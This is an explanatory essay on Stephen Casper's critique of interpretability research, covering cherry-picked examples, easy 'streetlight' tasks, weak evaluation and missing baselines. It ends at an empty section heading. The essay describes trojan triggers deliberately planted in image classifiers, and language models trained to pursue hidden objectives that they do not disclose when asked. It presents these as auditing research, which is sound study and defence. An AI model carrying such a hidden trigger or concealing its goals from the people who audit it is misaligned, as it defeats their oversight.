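# Stephen Casper's critique of interpretability research: easy problems, selected examples and missing baselines

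## What Casper argued and the standard behind it

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model produces its outputs. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, published a critique of the field, "EIS III: Broad Critiques of Interpretability Research", on the AI Alignment Forum. A database from that year listed 5,199 interpretability papers, but Casper argued that the field had produced few tools that could compete with the alternatives, and that practitioners hardly used them. He blamed a lack of engineering rigour, and above all the way researchers evaluate their methods, because too often nothing in a paper could show whether an explanation was any good.

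The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) began on 9 February 2023 as a series of twelve posts. In *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, Casper (2023) stated the series' thesis that interpretability research, inside and outside AI safety, "is not very productive and may be on course to stay this way". He admitted that the wording was bait and promised nuance later. The contents page of *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence* lists three later posts, parts XIII to XV. Two of them date from 2024 and are sharper in tone than most of the original twelve.

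Much of Casper's case predates the sequence. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey he wrote with three others, reviewed more than 300 works on explaining the insides of neural networks and judged the research "largely unproductive". It already made the same complaints about hand-picked examples, small models and guesses presented as findings. Casper also worked within the field, and later co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research.

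### What interpretability research tries to do

A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, joined by numerical weights that training adjusts, so nobody writes down the rules it follows. The usual check is a test set of examples held back from training, but a network can pass it for bad reasons. Zachary Lipton, one of the critics Casper cites, imagined a collection of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier could learn that orange means basketball and still score well on held-out pictures from the same collection. Interpretability researchers hope to find such faults, including ones nobody thought to test for, by looking inside the network.

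Feature attribution, or saliency, marks which parts of an input influenced the output. For example, a heat map over a photograph might show that the ears contributed most to the label "cat". Feature synthesis constructs new inputs that strongly activate part of a network or trigger a behaviour. In feature visualization, one kind of feature synthesis, a program starts from visual noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. The researcher then looks at the picture and tries to name what the neuron detects.

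A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers its neurons output for a given input. For example, researchers might record a language model's activations on true and false sentences, then test whether a probe can tell the two sets apart. Räuker and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows that the information is present but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

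In mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch, researchers try to reverse-engineer the computation itself, for instance by tracing how some neurons in an image model detect edges and how later ones combine the edges into curves. This is hard partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One SAE for a mid-sized language model turns a list of 5,376 numbers into a list of about 262,000, and researchers hope each entry will stand for one recognisable concept. They can then use the features for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs. In its "Golden Gate Claude" demonstration, Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge,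 and the chatbot kept bringing up the bridge.

Casper's favourite test case is the trojan, a fault that someone deliberately plants in a model so that a particular trigger in the input sets it off. An image classifier might work normally except that it labels any photograph containing a certain sticker as a fish. Ordinary testing will miss this unless the sticker happens to be in the test set. In a May 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Casper compared trojans to deceptive alignment, the worry that a model could behave well throughout training and testing but badly on some later cue. Both problems involve predicting what a model will do on inputs that nobody has tried.

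### The engineer's standard

Explanations of what neurons do are hard to check because there is usually no ground truth to compare them with. A person can check a classifier's label by looking at the photograph, but when a researcher claims that a group of neurons detects sarcasm, nobody independently knows what those neurons do. Räuker and colleagues point out that very plausible explanations often fail simple sanity checks or have counterexamples that are easy to find. Researchers also don't agree on what an explanation is for.

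Casper avoids this problem by judging interpretations on what people can do with them. The rest of the critique depends on this engineer's standard, under which an interpretation is good to the extent that it is useful. EIS III is fairly specific about what counts as useful. An interpretation may help someone predict how a system will behave on unfamiliar inputs, for example by leading an investigator to a trojan's trigger. It may guide an edit to the system, such as removing the trojan without damage elsewhere. Or it may allow engineers to replace the network with something simpler that does the same job, such as a decision tree. People can check each of these results without settling what "really" happens inside the network.

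Usefulness is an imperfect test of whether an account of a network is true. A mistaken account may suggest a repair that works, and a correct one may have no use for years. Engineers can accept this more easily than scientists can.

Casper gave Filan three reasons for insisting on engineering. Highly capable systems might arrive soon, and if they do, researchers will need working tools quickly. Most interpretability work within AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and he wanted a more even balance between that and engineering. Applications also give a signal of progress that free exploration does not, because it is hard to tell whether an insight was worth having until someone applies it. The last reason seems the strongest because it holds whatever one believes about the speed of AI progress or the proper mix of research.

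Filan asked whether a general science of deep learning might eventually prove very useful. Casper offered no argument in principle against this, but said he thought people had been making similar promises since about 2017 without any remarkable advance in that area. This is a weaker argument, because six years is a short time in which to judge a young science, and in the same conversation Casper described the field as to a large extent "pre-paradigmatic", with researchers still unsure what they were looking for.

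Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made a related objection in the comments under the opening post. He suggested that useful tools might be missing because researchers were following a sound plan whose other components did not yet exist, because they had only a rough sense that the work would help eventually, or because they were in the field for reasons that had little to do with catastrophic risk. Only the first explanation would be fully reassuring, and Greenblatt thought the second was very common. Casper found the first plausible but knew of no example that anyone had spelled out. Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, offered one: Anthropic's team was working on superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons, because it was an obstacle to understanding circuits in language models. A lack of tools in 2023 therefore does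 not show that a line of research is failing, but it does mean that the people pursuing it should explain what steps are missing.

### The critics Casper builds on

EIS III opens with a reading list of seven critical works. Two are Casper's own, as he notes. The other five come from outside his group, and each supplies a piece of the argument:

- Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), observed that researchers use the word for "diverse and discordant" goals.
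- Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), called for proper standards of evaluation, including trials on real tasks.
- Tim Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), brought in the social sciences and found that most researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good.
- Cynthia Rudin, writing in 2018, urged people who make high-stakes decisions to stop explaining black boxes and use models simple enough to understand directly.
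- Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2019), argued that interpretability is often a means to some further end, and that the end may be reachable without it.

In *EIS II* (2023) Casper quotes Krishnan's argument at length and then goes further, giving up on any special definition of interpretability. He writes that, for an engineer, interpretability tools are interchangeable with every other technique for describing, evaluating or debugging a model, so all of them should be judged on one common scale. Räuker and colleagues had limited the term to processes that characterise a system's computations "in human-understandable terms". Casper accepts that under his wider usage even measuring accuracy on a test set would count. A field that included test sets could hardly be accused of having no practical tools, so the charge of low productivity makes sense only against the narrower field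 usually called interpretability.

Calls for better evidence have continued since the sequence. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee and colleagues (2026) still saw a need to argue that interpretability methods must generate claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

### Which post makes which charge

Casper developed his critique over more than a year, and his targets changed during that time.

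| Post | Date | Target | Main charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIS III | February 2023 | Interpretability research in general | Evaluation by intuition or by weak, improvised measures; cherry-picking; small scale; heavy human labour; tools studied one at a time; few practical applications |
| EIS IV | February 2023 | Feature attribution | Poor evaluation; disappointing results on practical tasks |
| EIS VI | February 2023 | Mechanistic interpretability in AI safety | Cherry-picking; toy models and tasks; poor scaling; failure to do useful things |
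| EIS XIII | May 2024 | An Anthropic paper on SAEs | Streetlight demonstrations; cherry-picking; no comparison with baselines; overselling |
| EIS XIV | 2024 | Recent mechanistic work, SAEs especially | Good demonstrations, but mostly still toy or "streetlight" ones |

Evaluation by intuition means judging an explanation by whether it looks right to a person. EIS III ranks it lowest of three grades of evaluation, below both weak or ad hoc measurement and tests on useful tasks. Cherry-picking means presenting the best examples as if they were typical, such as printing six clear feature visualizations when most of the thousands left out are unclear. Casper connects both habits to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. If researchers reward explanations for looking neat, they will gradually select methods that work on the neat parts of a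 network, regardless of how well those methods work on the rest.

A baseline is a simpler or existing method that a new method must beat on the same task. If researchers use an SAE to make a chatbot more polite, the obvious baselines are asking it to be polite and training it further on polite text. Casper raises this idea from the start by repeatedly using the word "competitive", and he argues for it most strongly in the 2024 posts.

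Casper adopted the term "streetlight" late in the series. It comes from the old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there, and in research it means choosing a task because the method can handle it rather than because the task matters. EIS III does not use the term, and its nearest equivalent is the complaint that many methods had worked only on very small networks or toy problems. Casper comes closer in EIS VI, where he asks why mechanistic researchers had picked their particular tasks and notes that the papers did not explain the choice. He first writes of "streetlight demos" in EIS XIII, and in EIS XIV he places such demonstrations in the third of five tiers of rigour, one step below useful engineering.

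### What Casper does not claim

Casper took care not to dismiss the field. In the opening post, he called exploratory work "good and necessary". In EIS VI, he asked that it not take up most of the effort in mechanistic interpretability. He also asked researchers to be honest about whether their work is exploratory and to be able to explain how exploration could plausibly lead to something practical.

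Casper also qualified his criticism of individual papers. In EIS III, he faulted the evaluation in all four papers he examined from one major conference, but added that they may still be interesting or useful. He said the mechanistic studies in EIS VI had been foundational to his own thinking and made fairly compelling cases for their hypotheses. He described the Anthropic paper that prompted EIS XIII as "full of brilliant experiments". He also admitted that an earlier paper of his had relied solely on proxy measures, and that he had put the rosiest examples in his opening figures like everyone else. His criticism is mainly about the balance of the research and how much its tests can prove, so it would stand even if most of the findings were true.

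By EIS XIV, Casper also doubted that usefulness was enough. He added a tier above useful engineering for tools that bring a net benefit to safety, and wondered whether he should have worried less about mechanistic interpretability failing and more about what would happen if it succeeded. A method that helps engineers find faults might also help them build more capable systems faster, and by the engineer's standard alone that would be a success.

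## Choosing easy tasks and showing the best examples

Streetlighting (choosing easy tasks) and cherry-picking (showing only the best examples) can both make a method look better than it is, even when every reported result is accurate, but they need separate fixes. A random sample of results would expose cherry-picking, but the task could still be too easy. Researchers who choose a hard task can still show only the method's best outputs.

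The complaint about selected examples is older than Casper's series. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt warned that judging by eye can lead to cherry-picking, even unintentionally. They wrote that a vivid picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it accurately represents the network.

### How clear pictures reward the wrong methods

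In EIS III, Casper applies Goodhart's law to this habit of judging by eye. Simple mechanisms have an advantage because people recognise a curve detector more readily than a mechanism with no name. Researchers then put their most recognisable outputs in the figures, and the field compares methods by their best outputs. Casper wants methods that do well in the average or worst case. That seems right for safety work, since someone looking for a hidden fault cannot choose which part of the network contains it.

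Suppose a visualization method gives a clear picture for 50 of a network's 1,000 neurons. An author could fill a six-image figure with clear pictures, but if the author picked six neurons at random, the chance that none would be clear would be about 74% (0.95^6). Now suppose a rival method gives rougher pictures that still offer a usable clue for 400 neurons. Its figure would look worse, even though it would be more useful to anyone who has to inspect a neuron they did not choose.

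Casper accepts that a good opening picture helps readers, but he objects when authors build their argument from a series of chosen examples without testing it rigorously or correcting for the number of hypotheses they tried.

### Hand-picked and typical visualizations

Casper's main example in EIS VI is the cover of *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues, whose images are easy to describe. He sets it beside much murkier visualizations from OpenAI Microscope, an online library, which he says are quite typical. The contrast is striking but weak evidence, because Casper chose the layer himself and relies on his own experience to call it typical. The murkier images also come from Inception-v4, while Olah's team studied a different network, Inception V1.

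In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well such pictures help people predict what activates a feature map, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. In each trial, a participant saw some reference images that activated one feature map strongly and some that activated it very little. The references were either synthetic images from Olah's method or ordinary photographs. The participant then chose which of two new photographs also activated the feature map strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

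In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, 72% against 91%, and people who knew the field did no better than lay participants. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline, and the result surprised them.

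They also tested whether hand-picked visualizations are representative, and the result goes against Casper. Participants did only slightly better on feature maps that researchers had selected for their clear visualizations than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. With ten participants, the test could have missed a moderate effect. The test was also easy, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes and matching pictures is easier than saying what a feature map detects. Still, Casper cites the study for its result on photographs and does not mention this one.

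Olah and colleagues visualized a neuron that seemed to respond to cats, foxes and car hoods, then checked this against images from the dataset. Casper asks why researchers shouldn't use dataset images alone if those images settle the matter. A commenter replied that dataset images leave open which part of the image the neuron responds to, and that a synthetic image can isolate it. Casper agreed that visualizations can add to examples, but he still wanted a test on a real task. EIS III itself points out that synthetic images have another advantage, since photographs from a dataset cannot reveal a trojan's trigger if none of them contains it.

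### Plausible explanations of nothing

Selecting examples can mislead researchers even when they follow a fixed rule rather than picking convenient examples by hand. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the language model BERT by reading the sentences that activated each one most. A neuron could seem to encode a single simple concept, but the concept changed when they took the sentences from another dataset. They called this an "interpretability illusion".

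*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a more basic failure. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to track the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The equivalent test for AI is to apply an interpretability method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and see whether the method still produces an explanation.

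Interpretability methods often produce plausible results even on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this using a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this with some success. Earlier researchers had obtained plausible saliency maps, SAE features and circuits from random networks.

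Reporting these correlations is a statistical form of cherry-picking. At the usual 5% threshold, someone who tests 100 meaningless components should expect about five to look significant, and can then report only those five. Casper makes a similar complaint in EIS VI about a 2020 article by Olah and colleagues, in which the researchers picked several circuits from a large network without accounting for all the others they could have picked. A standard correction for multiple tests deals with most such cases, but it does not help when an effect is far above chance but no larger than the effect in a random network. For this, the paper recommends running the same analysis on randomized copies of the network. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the 5% level.

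Even with a randomized control, several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well, which the paper considers the deeper problem. The criticism also applies to Casper's engineer's standard, since a test of usefulness can give false positives if it has no such control. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. The published explanations of trained networks could still be right, because a method may find nonsense in a random network and real structure in a trained one, but researchers then need something other than plausibility to tell the two apart.

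### Tasks whose answers people can guess

The tasks Casper questions in EIS VI include curve detection in an image model, addition with remainders in a one-layer network, and "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. A person can guess how to do each of these before looking inside the network. He argues that this removes the hardest part of the job, coming up with the hypothesis, and that engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody can solve by writing down the steps. Because the choice of tasks was unexplained, he suspects that some results were "effectively p-hacked", meaning that researchers could have tried many tasks and reported the ones that worked.

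His most concrete case is Kevin Wang and colleagues' 2022 study of GPT-2 small, a real but modest language model. They looked at sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and "John gave a bottle of milk to" someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". They described the model's mechanism in three steps: find all the names so far, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains.

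Casper wrote a passage on which that procedure fails. Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and the next sentence begins "So Bob gave a gift of roller skates to". Bob and Charlie each appear twice, so the three steps give "Alice", but GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie". The model must have some way of finding indirect objects that the circuit does not explain. The example shows how a narrow choice of sentences can make an explanation seem to cover a general ability. It doesn't refute the account for the sentences that Wang and colleagues studied, and Casper praised their tests on those sentences.

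EIS VI also relies on selected examples, because Casper picked the studies himself. In EIS III, he had searched one conference's papers by title so that he could not choose convenient targets. The studies in EIS VI are prominent, so their faults matter, but a hand-picked list cannot show how common those faults are.

### Networks the solvers did not choose

In the next post, Casper offered a test that would avoid this problem. He trained two small networks on secret labelling rules and challenged researchers to work out each rule and how the network applied it. He and Neel Nanda offered prizes for charity. As far as he knew, a solution would be the first mechanistic explanation of how a network performs a task that the researchers had not chosen themselves.

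Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges within a few months, spending about 24 working hours on each before the final checks. The first network sorted handwritten digits into two classes. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, 2023) reports that the network compared each image with one particular picture of a "1". It put very similar and very dissimilar images into one class and everything in between into the other. This rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also identified 48 neurons that detected the "1", 31 that detected its negative, and 121 that did nothing.

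They then tested the mechanism with causal scrubbing. This method replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on a different image, chosen so that the swap should make no difference under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the network's answers should hardly change, and 93 to 94% of them stayed the same. Feature visualization, which Casper had heavily criticised, was among the tools they found most useful.

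The second network took two whole numbers and output yes or no. Casper's secret rule was a short program with square roots, a remainder and several thresholds, but the network had not learned it. In their second write-up, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn showed that the network had roughly memorised the pattern of answers as two overlapping masks, and output yes where both masks indicated yes. This explanation also passed a causal scrubbing test, with about 94% of answers correct. They could not recover the original rule, and argued that nobody could feasibly work it out from the weights.

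In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called the first solution a clear win and accepted the second "with an asterisk". He had expected the puzzles to last longer, and he regretted publishing the picture of the "1" as a hint, because it let one person find the first rule without looking inside the network. The second result worried him more. He argued that studying convenient tasks had led researchers to believe that networks contain neat programs, when many may simply interpolate between training examples. The solvers did not consider the second result a failure, since they wanted to know what the network was doing and had found out. They seem right, but the result does count against the hope that people could learn new facts about the world by reading them out of a trained model.

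In the same retrospective, written well before the 2024 posts, Casper described both challenges as "completely toy" and complained about "streetlight interpretability". A reader objected that toy problems take few resources, let people isolate one difficulty at a time, and give immature methods a chance to develop. Richard Ngo made a broader version of this case in a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), arguing that breakthroughs open up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. Easy cases also have known answers, so researchers can check a method on them before trusting it elsewhere. Small networks are not always easy to interpret, and researchers have yet to interpret the models in ARC's *AlgZoo*, which have fewer than 1,500 parameters. Casper's objection is strongest when researchers present success on an easy task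 as evidence about hard ones.

Researchers have since set similar tests with language models. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and teams who had not been told the objective tried to identify it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. The investigators do not choose the problem in these tests, but someone still has to invent the behaviour and plant it. For *Would This Change Your Answer*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. They asked AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's response. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

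### The 2024 sparse autoencoder paper

Casper makes both criticisms in his response to Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. The paper introduces its findings with four of them, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. In EIS XIII, Casper called work like this a series of "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept".

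Templeton and colleagues had said that they chose the four features for being straightforward, and that the four were not representative. They also examined a random sample later in the paper. For each of the four, they had another AI model rate how well about 1,000 activations of varying strength fitted the proposed concept. The strongest activations fitted well, and weaker ones less well. The researchers had more trouble measuring whether a feature responds every time its concept comes up. The paper discloses its selection of examples, so Casper's better point concerns its summary claims, such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", which a casual reader could easily take as statements about features in general.

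The steering experiments illustrate the streetlighting charge more clearly. For Golden Gate Claude, researchers found a clear feature first and then chose a task to fit it. In the comments, Casper said he would have preferred researchers to start with a list of edits that someone else had drawn up, try to make them with an SAE, and compare the SAE with other ways of editing a model.

One commenter thought the criticism too harsh, because it is important to know whether a method still works on a large model. Before the paper, nobody knew whether SAEs would work at that scale, and researchers outside the company could not have run the experiment on Claude. This is a good reply, because evidence that a method scales is a real finding even if the paper shows only its best examples, but it doesn't show how useful the features are.

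The five tiers of rigour in EIS XIV run from lowest to highest:

1. **Pontification:** researchers look at their results and assert what they mean.
2. **Basic science:** they use an interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and confirm it.
3. **Streetlight or toy demos:** they carry out a useful type of task, but on a toy, hand-picked or otherwise convenient case.
4. **Useful engineering:** they show that an interpretability tool does something useful that other techniques cannot do, or cannot do as well.
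5. **Net safety benefit:** they show that the tool also does more to reduce risk than to advance AI capabilities.

Casper placed Golden Gate Claude in the third tier, along with work he admired. In one such study, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024) used SAE features to remove a gender bias from a small model without any labels that separated gender from what the model was supposed to classify. He thought researchers had barely reached the fourth tier and that nobody had reached the fifth. His best candidate for the fourth was a 2023 study in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to expert players.

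Shortly before the Anthropic paper came out, Casper published ten predictions about it. The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces the list. He was confident of three results: people judging features by eye (99%), edits using hand-picked features (95%), and a hand-picked proof of concept for some useful type of task (80%). Among the seven harder results, he gave 25% to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that appeared in the SAE's training data, and 5% to fixing one that did not. By his count, the paper achieved the first three and none of the other seven.

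For each result with predicted probability *p*, Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points if it happened and −*p* if it did not. The total is therefore the number of results that happened minus the sum of the probabilities. Three happened and the probabilities add up to 3.74, so the score was 3 − 3.74 = −0.74, and Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations.

We can't conclude much more than that from the score. The three easy results contributed +0.26 and the seven hard ones −1.00, so the whole shortfall arose because Casper expected one hard result and saw none. If the seven were independent, his probabilities would give about a one in three chance of seeing none. The score also depends on how hopeful the forecaster was. Someone who had given every item a probability of zero would have awarded the same paper +3. The list is more informative than the total because it shows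 which practical results Casper was looking for and did not find.

The market was on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025, though eight was a high bar. When Casper made a new set of predictions in EIS XIV, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team pointed out a flaw in scoring papers this way. A team with a good result on one item would probably write a paper about that item alone, so the score would depend on how researchers divided their work into papers. Casper thought this was a good point and promised not to complain too much if the next paper did only one thing and did it really well.

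## How interpretability methods are evaluated

Even if a researcher chooses a hard task and publishes a random sample of results, readers may be unable to tell whether the explanations are right. In EIS III, Casper treats this as the field's central problem. He sorts existing practice into three grades: judging by intuition, weak or improvised measurement, and tests on useful tasks. He uses an imaginary neuron to explain the difference between them.

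### The dog neuron

Casper complains that researchers often report hypotheses as findings. For example, if a visualization of one neuron in an image classifier looks like dogs, "this neuron detects dogs" is still only a hypothesis. He cites two evaluation frameworks that gave explanations credit for "persuadability", roughly how satisfying people find them. He also criticises a 2022 study by Nelson Elhage and colleagues for measuring how easily people could form hypotheses about neurons, rather than whether the hypotheses were true.

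Next, the researcher shows the network many photographs and finds that the neuron responds more to dogs than to anything else. The prediction could have failed, so this is real evidence, but it is only a correlation. The neuron might respond to fur, or it might respond both to dogs and to something absent from these photographs. The network also might not use the neuron to label dogs.

Casper accepts the interpretation as meaningful only once it passes a final test, in which the researcher removes the neuron. The network then stops recognising dogs, including in pictures unlike those it was trained on, but does as well as before on everything else. The failure on dogs shows that the network relied on the neuron. The unchanged results elsewhere are evidence against a broader role, such as detecting fur, and the failure on unfamiliar pictures makes it less likely that the finding is peculiar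 to one dataset.

Even this last experiment is more a strong causal test than a useful application, because a classifier that cannot recognize dogs has no practical use. But it shows a degree of control that an engineer could use to remove a real fault. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because if several neurons contribute to the same function, removing one may change little even when its description is correct.

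### What goes wrong with improvised tests

Casper's middle grade covers experiments that are scientifically respectable but don't help an engineer. One of the two faults he finds in them is that the field has no common standard, so each team devises its own test and can pick a measure that makes its method look good. This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a new method is no better than an old one, and each of ten independent measures is equally likely to rank either one higher. The new method will rank higher on at least one measure with probability 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%.

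The other fault, another case of Goodhart's law, is scoring a method on the quantity it was trained to optimize. For example, researchers train an SAE to reproduce a model's activations using only a few features at a time. A low reconstruction error shows that the training worked, but not that the features mean anything or would help anyone find a fault in the model.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first fault with a shared benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, which has two tracks, four tasks and five models. It scores methods on how precisely and concisely they recover the causal pathways or variables behind a model's behaviour, so researchers who use it can no longer choose their own measure. But recovering a pathway is different from putting it to use, so by Casper's standard the benchmark makes evaluations in the middle grade more consistent without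 raising them to the top grade.

### Three useful tasks

Casper's top grade requires tests of the uses that define his engineer's standard: predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, guiding edits, and replacing a system with something simpler. He argues that these are the only possible uses, because an engineer can work with a system's inputs, work on the system, or get rid of it. His puzzles for mechanistic interpretability researchers came close to testing replacement, since he asked for each labelling rule as a short program.

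Casper's list is less complete than he suggests. A doctor may use an explanation to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, which changes neither the model nor its input. Chess experts have learned new concepts from AlphaZero without editing or replacing it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of use in its scheme, along with informing policy and guiding the design of later models.

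### Four papers from one conference

To show how rarely researchers reach the top grade, Casper searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a major AI conference, for "interpretability" in the title. He found four:

- Kong and Chaudhuri measured how much individual training examples influence a network that compresses and rebuilds images. Casper considered one of their checks trivial, one intuitive and one weak.
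- Arenas and colleagues devised a logical language for describing models, and their only experiments measured how long a computer takes to check statements about decision trees.
- Pan and colleagues made image models faster by skipping redundant parts of each picture, then judged by eye that the resulting saliency maps were "obviously" better than others.
- Ismail and colleagues trained networks to give cleaner saliency maps and measured how well the maps covered the important features, but did not connect this to a practical use.

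Casper concluded that none of the four papers evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find very compelling. His objections are specific enough for readers to check, but four papers are too few to support much of a claim about the field. If a share *p* of such papers would pass, the chance that four random ones all fail is (1 − *p*)^4, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. Even if the four had been chosen at random, their failure would therefore be compatible with a field in which half the papers pass.

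A title search for "interpretability" misses papers that use "interpretable" or "explanation" instead. Casper acknowledges that Arenas and colleagues were doing theory, and excluding their paper raises the upper limit to 63%. Casper was the only judge, and another reader might have passed Pan and colleagues, who produced a faster model, although Casper thought the speedup had little to do with interpretability.

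Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) conducted a much larger survey in *Position*, using a language model to answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers from NeurIPS and two other leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% included a study with users. The most common kind of evaluation, used in 56% of papers, tested faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model actually does.

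These figures fit Casper's view that the field produces many methods and seldom tests them on people. They don't settle his main claim, because none of them measures the share of papers that tested a method on a useful task. The closest figure is the 76% of papers that "demonstrate or discuss" a practical impact, but a paper can discuss an impact without testing for it. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%.

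### Looking for planted faults

Casper also tried to provide the kind of test he was asking for. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They did this by continuing its training on data that included a small number of altered or mislabelled images. Because they knew every trigger, they could check whether a tool had led people to the right one.

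The trojans came in three types, with four of each:

- **Patch:** a small image pasted into a photograph. A smiley face made the network answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time.
- **Style:** a change to the look of the whole picture. A piggy bank redrawn in the style of jellybeans became a "ruler" 96% of the time.
- **Natural feature:** an ordinary object that happens to be in the scene. A fork made the network answer "cicada" 31% of the time.

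The first experiment tested 16 feature attribution methods on the patch trojans. Casper and colleagues gave the methods images that already contained the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown fault would not have. They measured how closely each method's heat map matched the true position of the patch. For comparison, they used a simple edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using any information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers part of an image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than it on average, and the remaining ten did not.

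Five of the six methods that alter parts of the input and observe the effect beat the edge detector on average, compared with one of the ten that rely on the network's gradients (calculations of how sensitive the output is to each pixel). The measure may be a little unfair, since a method that marked only the smiley's eyes would score badly even if the network responded only to the eyes. Still, a method for explaining networks should easily beat an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

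The main experiment tested nine feature synthesis methods, which do not need images containing the trigger. Each method produced 100 pictures for each trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. For each method, a different group of 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth group saw the pictures from all nine methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged by trojan type from Casper and colleagues' published scores for each trojan.

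| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, an earlier tool for reconstructing triggers | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualization, inner neurons (Fourier) | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualization, output neuron (Fourier) | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualization, inner neurons (CPPN) | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualization, output neuron (CPPN) | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
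| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Robust feature-level adversaries, generator version | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Fourier and CPPN are two ways of representing an image while a program adjusts it. An adversarial patch is a small image that a program adjusts to push the network towards a chosen answer. Robust feature-level adversaries are patches made the same way but with an image generator, so they look more like real things. SNAFUE searches real photographs for ones that the network processes similarly to those synthetic patches.

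No method reached an average of 50%, and two variants of feature visualization did no better than guessing. The stronger methods led most people to the natural objects, but none worked reliably on style. Casper had asked for tools that do well in the average or worst case, and here every method's worst case was close to or below chance.

The three best individual methods all came from Casper and his collaborators, and two of them were new in this paper. EIS III warns about this situation, where the same team designs both the test and some of the methods. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and the team published the benchmark for others to use, but results from outsiders are stronger evidence.

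### The 2024 competition

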